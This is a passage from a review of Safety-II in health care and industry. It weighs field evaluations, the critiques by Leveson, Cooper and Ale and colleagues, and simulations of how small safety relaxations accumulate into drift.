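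The researchers learned about the near-collisions partly from interviews, and workers may be more likely to remember warnings that helped than warnings that distracted somebody. Even so, a courtesy carries little risk, because the crews still have to follow all the official procedures. Leaving a wristband unscanned, by contrast, removes a check. Both count as performance variability, so to encourage one and discourage the other, a manager needs to know whether an adjustment leaves the existing defenses in place.

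When the Australian nurses left the computer outside an infectious patient's room, a colleague sometimes stood at the door and read out the details while the nurse prepared and gave the medicine. This restored part of the check they had bypassed, but it took up a second nurse's time.

### Trying out Safety-II in hospitals

Critics of Safety-II say its advocates have little evidence that it works, and the evaluations so far give the critics some support. *Strategies and tools to learn from work that goes well* (Birkeli, Lindahl and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 22 articles describing 16 tools that health care staff use to learn from success or from everyday work. Five of the articles contained no empirical evaluation, and most of the others relied on interviews or surveys of staff, who generally welcomed the tools. The review excluded FRAM because other researchers had already reviewed it.

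A few studies used objective measures. Staff on a British acute medical unit held "Save of the month" discussions about why a case had gone well, and tried to make the helpful factors more reliable. Cardiac arrests reportedly fell by more than half, but the size of the fall is uncertain because Birkeli and colleagues give the earlier rate per 100 and the later one per 1,000.

In another study, staff in a British children's intensive care unit received positive reports for prescribing antibiotics to a "gold standard" or giving new ones promptly. The unit's use of antimicrobial drugs fell by 6.5%, and its use of meropenem, a powerful antibiotic, fell by 17.6%. Lower use may help prevent resistance, but it does not directly measure harm to patients. The program also rewarded staff for meeting a standard. If the program worked, that is evidence for praising good practice, which is compatible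 with even the most traditional view of safety.

Comparisons of safety culture before and after a program have mostly found no change. Staff at a Swedish neonatal intensive care unit spent five to ten minutes each afternoon discussing how they had succeeded that day. The 2025 review reports that *Experience of learning from everyday work in daily safety huddles* (Wahl and colleagues, 2022) found no difference on most measures of safety culture, and that staff had trouble getting used to talking about things that went well. The result is uncertain because survey respondents may have differed from non-respondents.

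Birkeli, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *No effect of learning from excellence on patient safety culture*, studied a program called Learning from Excellence, which began in Birmingham, England, in 2014. Staff report a colleague's excellent work, the colleague receives the praise, and a team examines some of the cases for lessons. A Norwegian unit that cares for patients after surgery introduced the program in November 2022. The researchers compared staff surveys from the two years before with surveys from the two years after, and used an intensive care unit at the same hospital as a comparison group.

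The study found no significant effect on work engagement, teamwork, working conditions or safety climate. The first three improved slightly relative to the comparison unit, and safety climate declined slightly. With only about 80 staff in the unit, the study could easily have missed a modest effect. The two units also differed in how sick their patients were and how much specialist training their nurses had.

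Staff initially read out a successful case before every shift, but stopped after six months because of feedback from the nurses. One improvement from the reports was a mandatory meeting before rounds for the sickest patients, so studying success had led the unit to add a rule. That is compatible with Safety-II, whose advocates accept some constraints, but it makes the results harder to interpret. If the unit had become safer, the new rule might have been the reason.

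Other projects have changed procedures, or proposed changes, without testing the effect on patients. In *A Safety-II approach to learn from practice variation in the diagnostic process*, researchers observed differences in how emergency department staff worked, identified the practices they considered best and helped the department adopt them. Many staff took up the changes, and other specialties copied some of them. A FRAM analysis at a veterinary hospital, *Using Functional Resonance Analysis Methodology to identify potential safety improvements*, found that the written procedures for giving drugs by infusion did not fit all the conditions in which staff worked, especially anesthesia and emergencies, and led to proposals for new tools and procedures. Such projects can find real problems, but high uptake cannot show that diagnoses or infusions have become safer, because staff may adopt a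 change for its convenience.

Researchers can run trials that measure harm. In *Can patient involvement improve patient safety?*, a team randomly assigned 33 wards in five British hospitals either to collect and discuss patients' safety concerns and positive experiences or to continue as usual. They found no significant effect on the rate of harm-free care after six or 12 months. The trial did not test Safety-II, but an evaluation of Safety-II could use the same design.

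Such a trial is more practical when the harm is common. The Norwegian unit treated about 850 patients a month. If 1% of them suffered preventable harm and a program halved that figure, researchers would need about 4,700 patients before the change and 4,700 after it for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is less than six months of data for each period. If the harm affected one patient in 10,000, they would need about 46 years of data for each period. Hospitals could therefore find out fairly quickly whether Safety-II reduces common harms, but measuring outcomes would take too long to show whether it prevents rare disasters.

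### Adjustments over many years

The field studies leave little doubt that people often adjust their work and usually have a reason. They do not settle whether the adjustments leave patients better off on balance, and they provide even less evidence on whether harmless adjustments accumulate, as Amalberti's framework predicts. Testing that prediction would take repeated measurements of the same workplace. Martini and colleagues had six years of records, but they compared patients within a day and did not examine whether the physicians' habits changed from year to year.

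In one of the British general practices, nurses read all the incoming test results, filed the normal ones and passed only the abnormal ones to the doctors. A doctor explained that the system went back to the 1980s, when the nurses would go through a handful of paper results over coffee. By the time Grant and colleagues visited, the smaller practices in the study were receiving about 30 results a day. A new doctor objected that a patient with a normal result can still need another test, and asked to see all the results for her own patients. The other partners called this "overly attentive".

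The risk grew without anyone in the practice having to change anything, because the same shortcut now applied to many more results. The partners may still have been right that the nurses rarely filed anything important. They could have checked by having a doctor reread a sample of the filed results. If none of 300 needed action, the true share of filed results needing action would probably be below 1%. Repeating the check every few years would show whether that share was rising.

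## 2014 to 2022: The critics of Safety-II and the replies to them

Safety specialists had other complaints about Safety-II besides the shortage of outcome data. Three long critiques appeared in 2020. Nancy Leveson, the MIT engineer who had helped edit the first book on resilience engineering, wrote one. M.D. Cooper, who works on safety in industrial workplaces, wrote another, and Ben Ale, Des Hartford and David Slater, who come from engineering and risk analysis, wrote the third. The critics object to different things, and on some points one critic's argument is the best defense of Hollnagel against another.

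### Does anyone believe in Safety-I?

Hollnagel's 2014 book presents Safety-II largely by contrast with Safety-I, so it matters whether anyone practices Safety-I. In *Safety III*, Leveson (2020) writes that she does not recognize Safety-I after 40 years in safety engineering, and she calls it a straw man.

Leveson takes her examples from Hollnagel's book. Hollnagel wrote that people who analyze accidents and assess risks usually assume that designers have foreseen everything that can go wrong. Leveson answers that engineers commonly talk about "unknown unknowns", and that anyone who thought designers had foreseen everything would put the risk at zero and have no reason to assess it. Hollnagel also wrote that engineers see people as components whose successes and failures they can describe like a machine's. Leveson objects that he cites nobody who thinks so, and that many designers count on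 operators to notice and correct equipment faults.

Her objection to the claim about components is weaker, because some engineers have done roughly what Hollnagel describes. In the human reliability assessments he criticized in 2005, they treat a person's chance of failing at a task much like a pump's. Leveson also concedes Hollnagel's point that investigators commonly explain accidents by failures and malfunctions. She ranks workplace safety and health care among the least successful fields, and says that people in them have concentrated on workers' behavior instead of redesigning the whole system.

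In health care, Hollnagel's description of Safety-I fits some bad practices, such as stopping an investigation at the last person to touch the equipment, but it fits the theory less well and does not describe the whole profession. According to Pedersen's *Standardisation or resilience*, promoters of Safety-II trace the orthodox view of patient safety to influential reports published around 2000, including the American report *To Err Is Human*. They say this view treats health care as stable and predictable, with standards as the obvious way to prevent errors. But Leveson's *Safety-III* (2026) points out that *To Err Is Human* blamed bad systems, not bad people. Lawton's *It Ain't What You Do (But the Way That You Do It)* (2018) argues that managers have not always followed this "systems thinking" when acting in the name of Safety-I, and that their lapses are no reason to dismiss it.

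Some people say that good engineers already do what Safety-II recommends. *What Safety-II Isn't*, a Safety Differently web essay that predates the critiques of 2020, replies that "we already do that" is a defensive shield that keeps people from asking exactly what they do and why.

Leveson's best example partly passes this test. In 1976 the United States set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System, to which pilots and controllers can voluntarily report hazards. Analysts look for patterns in the reports, and their findings have led manufacturers to change cockpits so that pilots make fewer errors. Analysts can use the system to find hazards before a crash, and it relies on people as a source of knowledge. But people usually send a report because something has bothered them, so the reports contain little about the ordinary flights that Hollnagel wants managers to study.

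Cooper (2020) adds in *The Emperor has no clothes* that analysts have compared planned work with real work since the 1960s. If Leveson and Cooper are right, Safety-II is less new than Hollnagel suggests, but it could still be good advice, especially in workplaces that have the bad habits.

### Safe acts and lucky ones

Leveson also doubts that people can learn what is safe from work that goes well. In her example, her husband always fills the tank before bringing the car home, so she never checks the fuel gauge. One day he doesn't fill it, and she is stranded far from a gas station. All she had learned from the earlier trips was that she didn't need to check.

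In her 2026 paper, Leveson describes a real hospital case of the same sort. A nurse had never given a certain medicine before surgery in similar cases, and leaving it out had done no harm. Then the hospital introduced a new operation that did require it, but nobody told the nurse. The doctor was confused about who was responsible, the electronic record did not specify it, and everyone involved thought somebody else was giving the medicine. Three such incidents occurred before investigators worked out how the system had produced them.

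The saw operator who lost his thumb had put his fingers in danger on all 1,500 cuts and had been lucky, whereas the nurse's habit was harmless until the hospital changed the operation. Their records of success would have looked the same to both of them. But the saw operator needed to take a hazard he already knew about more seriously, while the nurse needed to be told about the change.

Leveson could defensibly claim that people cannot work out the size of a risk from their own uneventful record, but she goes too far when she writes that operators cannot know whether their actions are safe until an accident or near miss occurs. The saw operator could see the blade, and a crane operator with an accurate load gauge knows how close the load is to the limit. If only accidents and near misses revealed danger, engineers could not identify hazards in advance either, and Leveson's own approach requires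 them to do so.

*What Safety-II Isn't* calls it a misconception that Safety-II is only about success. It says Safety-II covers every outcome, from routine work and exceptionally good performance to near misses and disasters. That answers critics who say Safety-II advocates ignore failure. It does not solve the fuel tank problem, because someone who has studied every previous trip, good and bad, still has to check the gauge to know how much fuel is left.

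Leveson also writes that engineers learn very little from what goes right, and nothing from looking only at the millions of times structures stay up. Another critique contains a point in Hollnagel's favor. Ale, Hartford and Slater (2020), in *Variability*, note that investigators seldom know how common a deviation is on ordinary days, which they call the denominator problem. For one model of occupational risk, researchers therefore surveyed workers about how far they complied with the rules and why they sometimes did not.

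Ale and colleagues do not conclude that a deviation is harmless because it has not led to an accident. When investigators trace a car crash to a defect, the manufacturer often has to recall tens of thousands of cars that have the same defect but have not crashed. A deviation may also not have led to an accident because it weakens only a second or third line of defense, which people rarely need.

### Locked doors and recoverable mistakes

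Hollnagel argues that constraining people's variability to prevent failures also interferes with success. Leveson's counterexample is the cockpit door, which pilots have to lock to keep out anyone who wants to harm the aircraft. On rare occasions the lock itself does harm, as in March 2015, when the copilot of a Germanwings airliner locked the captain out and flew into a mountainside in the French Alps, killing all 150 people aboard. Leveson thinks such cases are much less likely than attempts by outsiders to get in, so she would keep the door locked even though this constraint will sometimes block the right action.

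Leveson is comparing risks here, but she gives no figures. Aven (2022) observes in *A risk science perspective on the discussion concerning Safety I, Safety II* that the literature on these approaches covers risk only to a limited degree, and argues that risk analysis would help people choose a suitable approach. For the door, this would mean estimating how often each kind of event would occur with and without the lock, and how many people would die. Without such estimates, the question can't be settled by Hollnagel's general warning about constraints or Leveson's general support for protective design.

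Engineers can also choose a middle option between forbidding an action and allowing it freely. Leveson gives the example of electronic prescribing software that detects a possibly lethal dose and prompts the doctor to confirm it. The doctor can still prescribe an unusual dose for an unusual patient, but a typing error is less likely to reach the pharmacy.

Leveson aims to design systems so that people can vary how they work without creating a hazard, and so that something else prevents a loss if they exceed the safe limits. One of her examples is positive train control, which automatically stops a train that is about to go where it should not. The American railroad workers who warned one another over the radio prevented some possible collisions, but only because somebody happened to be listening.

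Leveson acknowledges that automatic protection can also block the adjustment that would have saved people. When an Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in 1993, its software prevented the pilots from using reverse thrust to slow down. In the Boeing 737 MAX accidents, software acting on faulty sensor data pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it. Leveson asks who should have final authority in such cases, but she has no general answer. These accidents support Hollnagel's worry about constraints, although the remedy may be to improve the constraint rather than remove it.

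Hollnagel wrote that people can notice when something is going wrong and step in before the situation becomes serious. Leveson replies that they can do so only if the designers have made it possible, and she sets three conditions:

- People can tell that the system has entered a hazardous state while there is still time to prevent a loss.
- They have accurate and timely information about the state of the system, so that they can work out what to do.
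- They have some action available that reverses the mistake or moves the system to a safe state, like the "undo" button in a word processor.

Airline pilots have sometimes had no warning that an engine was failing because the autopilot compensated for it so well. They learned of the problem only when the autopilot could no longer compensate, which left them too little time to diagnose it. At the Fukushima nuclear plant in 2011, the tsunami flooded electrical equipment in the basement. The operators were well trained, but they lost both their instruments and the power they needed to bring the reactors under control.

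Leveson restated the conditions in 2026, applied them to software as well as people, and credited them to Rasmussen, who had argued in the 1980s that designers should make errors visible and reversible. She also admitted that designers cannot give anyone unlimited information or control, so some events will always be impossible to recover from.

The conditions help a manager decide which adjustments to tolerate, a question the white papers left open. At the busy British pharmacy, staff sent some medicines out before the pharmacist had checked that they suited the patient. The pharmacist might find a mistake that evening, but the patient might already have taken the drug, so this adjustment fails the condition about recovery. If the staff had prepared the medicines early but kept them on the shelf until the pharmacist had checked them, they would still have saved some time, and the pharmacist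 could have corrected any mistake.

Hollnagel would probably accept all this. Leveson quotes him as saying that organizations should support improvisation by showing people the resources and constraints of their situation and helping them anticipate the consequences of their actions. She replies that hardly anyone would disagree, that human factors specialists have worked on providing such support for decades, and that it is much harder than he implies. Displays that predict a system's future state, for instance, can make operators less vigilant. Her complaint that Safety-II concentrates almost entirely on the human operator is therefore somewhat unfair to its stated aims. It is fairer to the white papers' practical advice, which includes a good deal on asking people how they work but little on designing equipment that lets them recover.

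### How thin is the evidence?

Cooper mainly objects that companies and regulators have adopted ideas that nobody has shown to work. He groups Safety-II with two related movements under the name "New View". One is Dekker's Safety Differently, and the other is Human and Organizational Performance, which began in the American nuclear industry.

Cooper calls his article a position paper, and he ran no experiment. He compared 12 propositions from articles by two advocates, Gantt and Green, with existing research. The propositions include the statements that safety is "the presence of positives not the absence of negatives", that the absence of accidents does not indicate safety, and that people create success far more often than they are involved in failure.

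Cooper relied on two literature reviews for evidence about outcomes. Patriarca and colleagues reviewed 472 publications on resilience engineering, and Cooper notes that they reported none that demonstrated an effect on safety performance. Pillay reviewed 46 works on resilience engineering and safety management and concluded that there were no quantitative studies of whether resilience engineering was useful. Pillay's conclusion is the stronger evidence, because Cooper infers the other result from what Patriarca and colleagues did not mention.

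Some of Cooper's other comparisons are less direct. To test the idea that safety is the presence of positives, he cites Australian construction companies, which since 1994 have used indicators that track what managers do to improve safety. Researchers rarely found reliable links between these indicators and safety outcomes. That is a good reason to doubt the indicators, but they count management activities and don't assess whether a crew can cope with an unexpected problem.

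Cooper regards deep-sea fishing as the clearest comparison of the two philosophies. Skippers who make all the decisions themselves keep fishing in increasingly dangerous conditions, which Cooper describes as resilience engineering in its pure form. Where the industry has introduced formal safety structures, the rate of fatal accidents has halved. This is a strong argument against leaving skippers to decide alone, but nobody had introduced Safety-II on the boats. Its advocates want managers to dampen harmful adjustments, and these skippers have no manager above them.

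Cooper also says that resilience engineering means running a system as close as possible to failure and repeatedly testing its limits. He takes this claim from a phrase in Pillay's review, and it is hard to reconcile with the sacrifice judgments that Woods wanted NASA to make. Cooper has a stronger case against Dekker, who called for "safety anarchists" and for companies to give workers much more authority over safety. But Cooper uses the dictionary meaning of "anarchy", whereas Dekker was describing people who trust expertise more than process and resist petty rules. In criticizing Hollnagel's allies, Cooper comes close to attacking a position that nobody holds, which is what Leveson accused Hollnagel of doing.

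The two critics also disagree about what an accident-free record means. Cooper thinks that, provided people report honestly, an absence of incidents suggests that a company is doing the right things. Leveson thinks it often makes people overconfident. Cooper's view has some merit for common injuries, but deaths are so rare that their absence at a single workplace is nearly useless as evidence of safety. Cooper reports that 5,333 of about 125 million American workers died of injuries at work in 2019. A company with 100 workers and ten times that death rate would still have about a 65% chance of going ten years without a death.

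Measuring success by reported injuries can also encourage people to hide incidents. Leveson cites research from the 1970s on schemes that rewarded groups for having the fewest accidents and incidents. People reported fewer incidents, but serious accidents increased because the groups hid minor events, so nobody could investigate them. Cooper lists suppressed reports among the profession's unethical practices. He asks the New View's advocates what they would measure instead, and he is right that they have not given a clear answer.

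The most candid reply to Cooper came six years later, in *Resilience Engineering concepts, Safety-II language, FRAM practice, and co-creating communities*. Sujan, Lounsbury and colleagues (2026) describe Hollnagel's lasting contribution to patient safety as a reframing rather than a fixed doctrine or a set of interventions. This explains why there is no simple trial of Safety-II, since researchers can hardly randomize wards to a point of view as they can to a daily meeting. It also limits what advocates can promise. If Safety-II is a way of asking better questions, it deserves credit when those questions lead people to problems like the unread findings in the Danish scan reports. But a hospital that pays for a Safety-II program still needs to know whether the program helps patients, and the evaluations published since Cooper wrote have mostly found no change in safety culture.

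Cooper's demand for evidence also applies to the alternatives to Safety-II. Leveson attributes aviation's safety record to the systems approach that she recommends to hospitals, while EUROCONTROL credits everyday adjustments. The record alone cannot establish either claim. Cooper can cite many more studies of conventional methods than of Safety-II. One of these methods is behavior-based safety, in which workers observe one another and give feedback. Cooper has spent much of his career on it and ranks it among the most successful methods in the field's history.

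### When coping replaces engineering

Ale and colleagues accept that people often have to bend rules to keep things moving. But they argue that once engineers and managers know that people will cope, engineers are tempted to stop analyzing what could go wrong and to leave out protective equipment that the analysis would have called for. The organization saves money on both the analysis and the equipment, but is then surprised by events it could have foreseen.

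This could happen without anyone being careless. Suppose a storage tank would overflow ten times a year if nobody intervened, but operators notice in time on 99% of those occasions. The company then has about one spill every ten years. If a spill costs $200,000, an automatic shutoff would save about $20,000 a year, so a manager will probably reject one that costs $50,000 a year. Later the company cuts its staff, and the remaining operators catch only 90% of the overflows. Now there is about one spill a year, and the shutoff would easily pay for itself. But the company has already decided against it, and nobody has a reason to reconsider until the spills begin.

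The manager's arithmetic was correct, but he or she wrongly treated the operators' success rate as a fixed property of the plant. As operators cope better, an engineered safeguard seems less valuable, and the plant depends more on the conditions that let them keep coping.

Ale and colleagues think this happens in industries with expensive, long-lived structures. An organization that has always managed to cope develops a "culture of coping", its structures slowly deteriorate, and nobody notices until a bridge collapses. They also describe a worker replacing a broken part with one that does not meet the specification but works. The machine runs, but the company no longer knows how much margin the part has against wear, weather and age, or whether to inspect it more often.

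They offer no evidence that organizations influenced by Safety-II spend less on engineering than others. They acknowledge that a company that follows Safety-I can develop the same dependence if it approves safety improvements mainly by weighing costs and benefits. This temptation predates Hollnagel, but a manager who wants to refuse the shutoff could now cite Safety-II in support.

Defenders can reply that such a manager would be misusing Safety-II. *What Safety-II Isn't* says it would be very foolish to discard existing practices blindly, and Ale and colleagues also conclude that organizations need both approaches, like a person who wears a belt and suspenders. But Ale and colleagues still want to reduce variability and the uncertainty it brings as far as possible, while Hollnagel expects much of that variability to be useful. The disagreement hardly matters for the storage tank, because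 a shutoff that works only when the tank is nearly full does not stop the operators from doing anything useful. It matters more on a hospital ward, where a new safeguard usually takes up somebody's time.

Ale and colleagues also ask whose success counts. In 1992 an airliner crashed at Faro airport in Portugal, killing dozens of people, and the airport reopened within 24 hours. The airport was resilient, but the crash was a disaster for the passengers and their families. Hollnagel has an answer, since his definition counts only outcomes that are intended and acceptable, and the deaths were neither. But someone has to decide which outcomes are acceptable and to whom. Leveson faces the same difficulty, because she defines safety as freedom from losses that the system's stakeholders consider unacceptable.

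### Two complaints about drift

Both Leveson and Ale et al. invoke Rasmussen's account of drift. A critic could argue that Safety-II leaves out how small adjustments add up, or that it includes warnings about drift but no way for managers to detect it. Only the criticism about detection holds up well.

Ale and colleagues use a white storage tank to illustrate how small deviations accumulate. Somebody postpones a paint job and leaves a little rust, which seems harmless, and some years later everyone is used to the tank being brown. Ale and colleagues add that deviations that cause no early trouble are the most likely to persist, because people would soon stop doing anything that quickly led to an accident.

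Ale and colleagues also cite the 1977 runway collision of two airliners at Tenerife, which killed 583 people. Airlines had diverted aircraft to a small airport, the pilots varied widely in experience, the controllers had limited English, and visibility was poor. Ale and colleagues say that aviation treated each of these conditions as routine, and that all of them could be taken for intelligent coping. Hollnagel designed FRAM to trace this sort of combination, so the collision is a poor example of something he ignored. The collision also happened on one afternoon, whereas the tank took years to turn brown.

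Leveson gives an example of gradual accumulation from American outpatient surgery. To save money, hospitals have moved increasingly complex procedures into units where patients go home the same day. To offset the added risk, they introduced controls such as minimum staffing, checklists, and a pause before each procedure to confirm the details. These controls slow the work, so doctors and nurses often waive them, which weakens the defenses even as the operations become more demanding. Leveson does not report how many patients this has harmed.

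Her example also supports Hollnagel's account of how people trade thoroughness for efficiency, and it is hard to reconcile with her own criticism of him. In 2020 she objected to his statement that safety competes with productivity under Safety-I, and argued that the most effective safety measures make work more productive. That is true of a good machine guard, but staff in the surgical units evidently found that the controls competed with productivity.

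Both Safety-II white papers warned about accumulation but gave managers little help in detecting it. Leveson called their advice to monitor and manage variability "quite easy to say and quite difficult to actually do". A manager has to recognize whether a change in someone's behavior is leading toward harm, and anyone who could always tell could automate the job.

In 2026 Leveson went further and wrote that the Safety-II literature mentions no way of anticipating events. That is wrong, since analysts have used FRAM to look for problems in guidelines before hospitals adopted them. However, FRAM can show that a function now happens later or less precisely than it used to, but it doesn't measure the margin, which is how much later the function could happen before somebody got hurt.

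Ale and colleagues suggest filling the gap with continuous records of ordinary operation. They describe a British project that uses data on train movements to understand why trains pass red signals, a similar project at a chemical plant, and national registers that include uneventful operations as well as those with complications. This approach is close to what Hollnagel wants because it studies normal work, but it produces numbers that people can follow from year to year. It works best when people can compare those numbers with a known limit, such as a red signal.

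Leveson's approach can supply some of the missing limits. Engineers who analyze a hazard have to make assumptions about how people will operate the system, and she wants someone to keep checking that those assumptions hold. Suppose a plant is safe as long as operators respond to an alarm within ten minutes. If the average response takes four minutes one year, six the next and eight the year after, managers can see the margin shrinking before an accident. They also need to look at the slowest responses, because an average of eight minutes may already include some that took twelve.

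This works only for written-down assumptions, and only if the managers do not respond by changing the limit to 15 minutes, as NASA in effect did with the O-rings. It would not have helped the nurse who left out the medicine before the new operation, because nobody had thought to record who should give it. Somebody might have found this out by spending a morning with the surgical team and asking each person what they were relying on the others to do.

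## How small relaxations add up: calculations and simulations

The field studies could not show whether harmless adjustments accumulate. Calculations and simulations can show how they would accumulate and why the people involved might not notice, but not how often this happens.

### What a clean record can rule out

Leveson's argument that people mistake luck for safety can be put in numbers. If each trial carries a risk *p* of harm, the chance of *n* harmless trials in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. If the risk were any higher, a run of *n* harmless trials would occur less than 5% of the time, so 3/*n* is the approximate 95% upper bound on the risk.

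The saw operator had made about 1,500 cuts without injury, so the upper bound on his injury risk was 0.2% per cut. At 20 cuts a day, that risk would mean an average of one injury every 25 working days. A saw that dangerous still has about a 5% chance of running for three months without hurting anyone.

The true risk was probably far lower, but the operator could not show this from his own record. He would have needed 300,000 harmless cuts, or about 60 years of work, to bring the bound down to one in 100,000. Sixty operators could collect the same evidence in a year if they all cut wood the same way and someone counted the cuts.

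Drift weakens the evidence further, because the formula assumes a constant risk. If the operator had fed the boards faster for his last 50 cuts, only those 50 would be direct evidence about the faster method, and the upper bound on its risk would be 6%. Each relaxation restarts the count, but people tend to keep relying on the old total. A warehouse team that now stacks pallets six high may feel reassured by years of safe stacking, even though most of those stacks were four high.

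### Three checks that slip together

People in organizations tend to do a check a little less carefully, and they rarely drop it all at once. The effect depends on whether several checks weaken at the same time. The figures below are illustrations, not measurements.

Three independent checks that each miss 1% of faults together let through one fault in a million. If each check's miss rate rises to 2%, they let through eight in a million. The people doing any one check miss twice as many faults as before, but eight times as many get past all three.

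The slips might instead share a cause, such as short staffing. If every check misses 11% of faults on the same tenth of occasions and 1% on the rest, each still misses 2% on average. But about 134 faults in a million now get past all three checks, nearly 17 times as many as when the slips were independent. An auditor who examined the checks one at a time would find the same 2% in both cases.

The auditor could tell independent checks from checks that share the same bad days by planting test faults and following each one through two checks. The second check misses 2% of the faults that the first missed if the checks are independent, but 6.5% if they share bad days. Pairs of misses are also about ten times as common as triple misses, so the auditor would find the problem much sooner than by waiting for a fault to get past all three checks.

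Of the 134 faults that get through, 133 do so on the bad days. Cutting the miss rate on those days from 11% to 5% would reduce the total to about 13, whereas perfect checking on all the other days would prevent only one. This supports Safety-II's attention to working conditions, since extra staff on the bad days could prevent more faults than a general reminder to be careful.

*Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) describes how several safeguards can loosen in this way after engineers have approved a system. In the paper's example, an airport shortens the time each aircraft spends on a large runway in clear, dry weather to handle more traffic. Before a system goes into use, its developers may write a safety case, a documented argument that the system will be safe if certain safeguards hold. If operators later loosen several safeguards in turn and no incident follows,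 they may not notice that they are no longer operating under the conditions assumed in the safety case.

### Simulating Rasmussen's model

The slips are an input to calculations like these. To study why people keep relaxing safeguards, researchers have used system dynamics, which simulates a workplace as a set of quantities that grow or shrink, such as a backlog of tasks, and the feedback loops that connect them.

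In *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* (2017), Morrison and Wears simulated Rasmussen's account of migration toward the safety boundary. The organization in their model was under pressure to improve its performance. In a variety of scenarios, it drifted as Rasmussen had described and ended up "flirting with the margin", operating at a very high risk of catastrophe. Their experiments also pointed to some ways of making such a system safer.

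The simulation shows that the forces Rasmussen describes produce the result he attributes to them. This is a useful test of his reasoning, because an explanation in words can sound convincing even when the forces it describes would not produce the result. Morrison and Wears took the forces from the theory they were testing, so the simulation is not evidence that real workplaces contain them in the same strengths.

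In *A brief look at Going Solid and the Dynamics of Safety* (2015), the physician and safety researcher Richard Cook describes a "marginal boundary" of rules and policies that lies inside the accident boundary. People correct the first crossings, but after repeated crossings without an accident they come to treat them as normal, much as Vaughan described at NASA.

### When staffing follows the shortcut

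Lyneis and Madnick (2009), in *Preventing Accidents and Building a Culture of Safety*, simulated how busy periods can have a lasting effect on safety. In their model of a generic organization, people follow the rules more closely after incidents because of fear of injury and pressure from managers, and less closely when they have a backlog of work because safety tasks take time.

The crucial feedback loop involves staffing. Over about six months, the organization adjusts its number of staff to match how long tasks currently take. If people have been skipping safety tasks, the work appears to need fewer people.

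Suppose ten people each work 40 hours a week and together handle 400 jobs a week. Each job takes 50 minutes plus ten minutes of checks. During a busy spell, they cut the checks to four minutes. A manager who looks at the recorded times will conclude that 400 jobs need only nine people, and may not replace the next person who leaves. When demand returns to normal, the remaining nine have time for only four minutes of checks per job.

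Lyneis and Madnick ran their model for three simulated years under different conditions:

| Demand for work | What supports compliance | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rises once by 5% and stays there | Fear of injury | Incidents remain permanently higher |
| Rises once by 5% and stays there | Fear of injury and enforcement by managers | Incidents return almost to their original level, and the organization hires more staff |
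| Varies randomly around an unchanged average | Fear of injury and enforcement by managers | Compliance begins a slow decline around month 20 |
| Varies randomly around an unchanged average | The same, with enough staff for full compliance | Incidents fall and vary less, but each person completes far fewer tasks |
| Varies randomly around an unchanged average | Fear, enforcement and learning from incidents, without the extra staff | The rules improve, but compliance declines and most of the benefit disappears |
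| Varies randomly around an unchanged average | All of these, including the extra staff | Incidents fall to their lowest level |

Surprisingly, random variation in the workload did more damage than a permanent increase. A permanent increase keeps up the pressure until managers realize they need more people. When the workload varies randomly, managers get no such signal, and each busy spell can leave standards slightly lower and the staff slightly smaller.

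Learning also had an unexpected side effect. Better rules led to fewer incidents, so managers saw less reason to enforce them and compliance fell.

The staffing loop has some support outside the simulation. Lyneis and Madnick compare it with a call center study by Oliva and Sterman, who found that the time spent on each call declined, which lowered both the standard of service and the capacity to handle later calls.

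A defender of Safety-II could object that the model assumes what is in dispute. Its rules vary in effectiveness, but following them always makes work safer, so no simulated worker can prevent an incident by departing from a rule. The model therefore shows how compliance can erode, but not that the erosion is harmful. The objection is weaker when time pressure eliminates a plainly useful step, such as a pharmacist's check before a patient takes a medicine.

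### The confidence trap

Another simulation follows an industry and its regulator over ten years. *The Confidence Trap in Operations Management* argues that an absence of disasters leads the two to cooperate too closely and limits oversight, which eventually causes a disaster.

The supplement, *Model documentation Confidence Trap Resubmission*, sets out the equations. In the model, engineers learn from the common failures of a new technology, and those failures become rarer. The regulator then trusts the operator more, and together they let the capacity to prevent disasters shrink. The operator keeps trying to raise productivity at the expense of safety. The industry revises its safety standards less often, although changes in technology keep outdating them. A disaster occurs when its likelihood, on a scale from 0 to 1, exceeds the remaining capacity to prevent it.

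In the main run, a whistleblower speaks up around month 52, without much effect, and the disaster comes around month 63. The researchers then raised and lowered each of the 12 most influential settings by 10%, and all 24 runs ended in disaster.

Some larger changes prevented a disaster within the ten years, including reducing the normal level of cooperation between regulator and operator from 0.5 to 0.3 or less. Whistleblowers who spoke up much sooner also prevented it, but they had to do so six times. Doubling the effect of engineering knowledge on industry standards barely prevented it, since by the end the likelihood of disaster had reached 0.43 and the capacity to prevent it had shrunk to 0.45. Starting with perfect safety only delayed the disaster.

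The 24 disasters are weaker evidence than they seem, because the researchers chose the model's settings to reproduce the history of real cases, including a disaster at Alaska Airlines. They set the point at which whistleblowers speak up specifically to get this match. The runs show that the result holds under small changes to one setting at a time, but they cannot show how often industries fall into the trap.

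The equations also include an effect that opposes drift. The pursuit of productivity lowers the operator's level of safety, but the industry's standards raise it again, more strongly the further it falls. If productivity stayed 10% below its target and the standards never changed, the operator's safety would settle at about 83% of the standard. In the full model, the standards also erode, and the operator's safety declines with them.

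### What makes work settle or drift

The Safety-II defense depends on work reaching a stable balance. If people continually adjust and the workplace remains safe, something must restore the safety margin as fast as pressure uses it up. A simplified calculation shows how easily that balance can fail.

The warehouse floor in the earlier example starts with a margin of 20 tonnes. Commercial pressure adds two tonnes of stock a year. Managers compare the margin with their 20-tonne standard and remove stock at a yearly rate of half the shortfall. The margin settles at 16 tonnes, where the shortfall is four tonnes and managers remove two tonnes a year, as much as pressure adds.

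A second warehouse is under the same pressure and has equally diligent managers, but its standard also moves toward current practice, at a yearly rate of half the gap. The shortfall settles at two tonnes, while the standard and the margin both fall by about a tonne a year, until the margin is gone after about 19 years. An auditor who compared each warehouse with its own current standard would rate the second one higher every year, because it is at most two tonnes short and the first ends up four tonnes short.

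In general, if pressure uses up *a* tonnes of margin a year, managers correct the shortfall at rate *b* and the standard follows practice at rate *c*, the margin eventually falls by *ac*/(*b* + *c*) tonnes a year. While the pressure continues, stronger correction slows the decline, but the decline stops only if the standard stays fixed.

This is a problem for Safety-II, because a manager who rewrites procedures to match how people work is moving a standard toward practice. That is sometimes right, as it may have been for the French anesthetists who stopped recording all their plans the day before surgery. It becomes dangerous when the required margin moves too. The warehouse can let its staff choose how to arrange the pallets and still keep the limit on the total weight.

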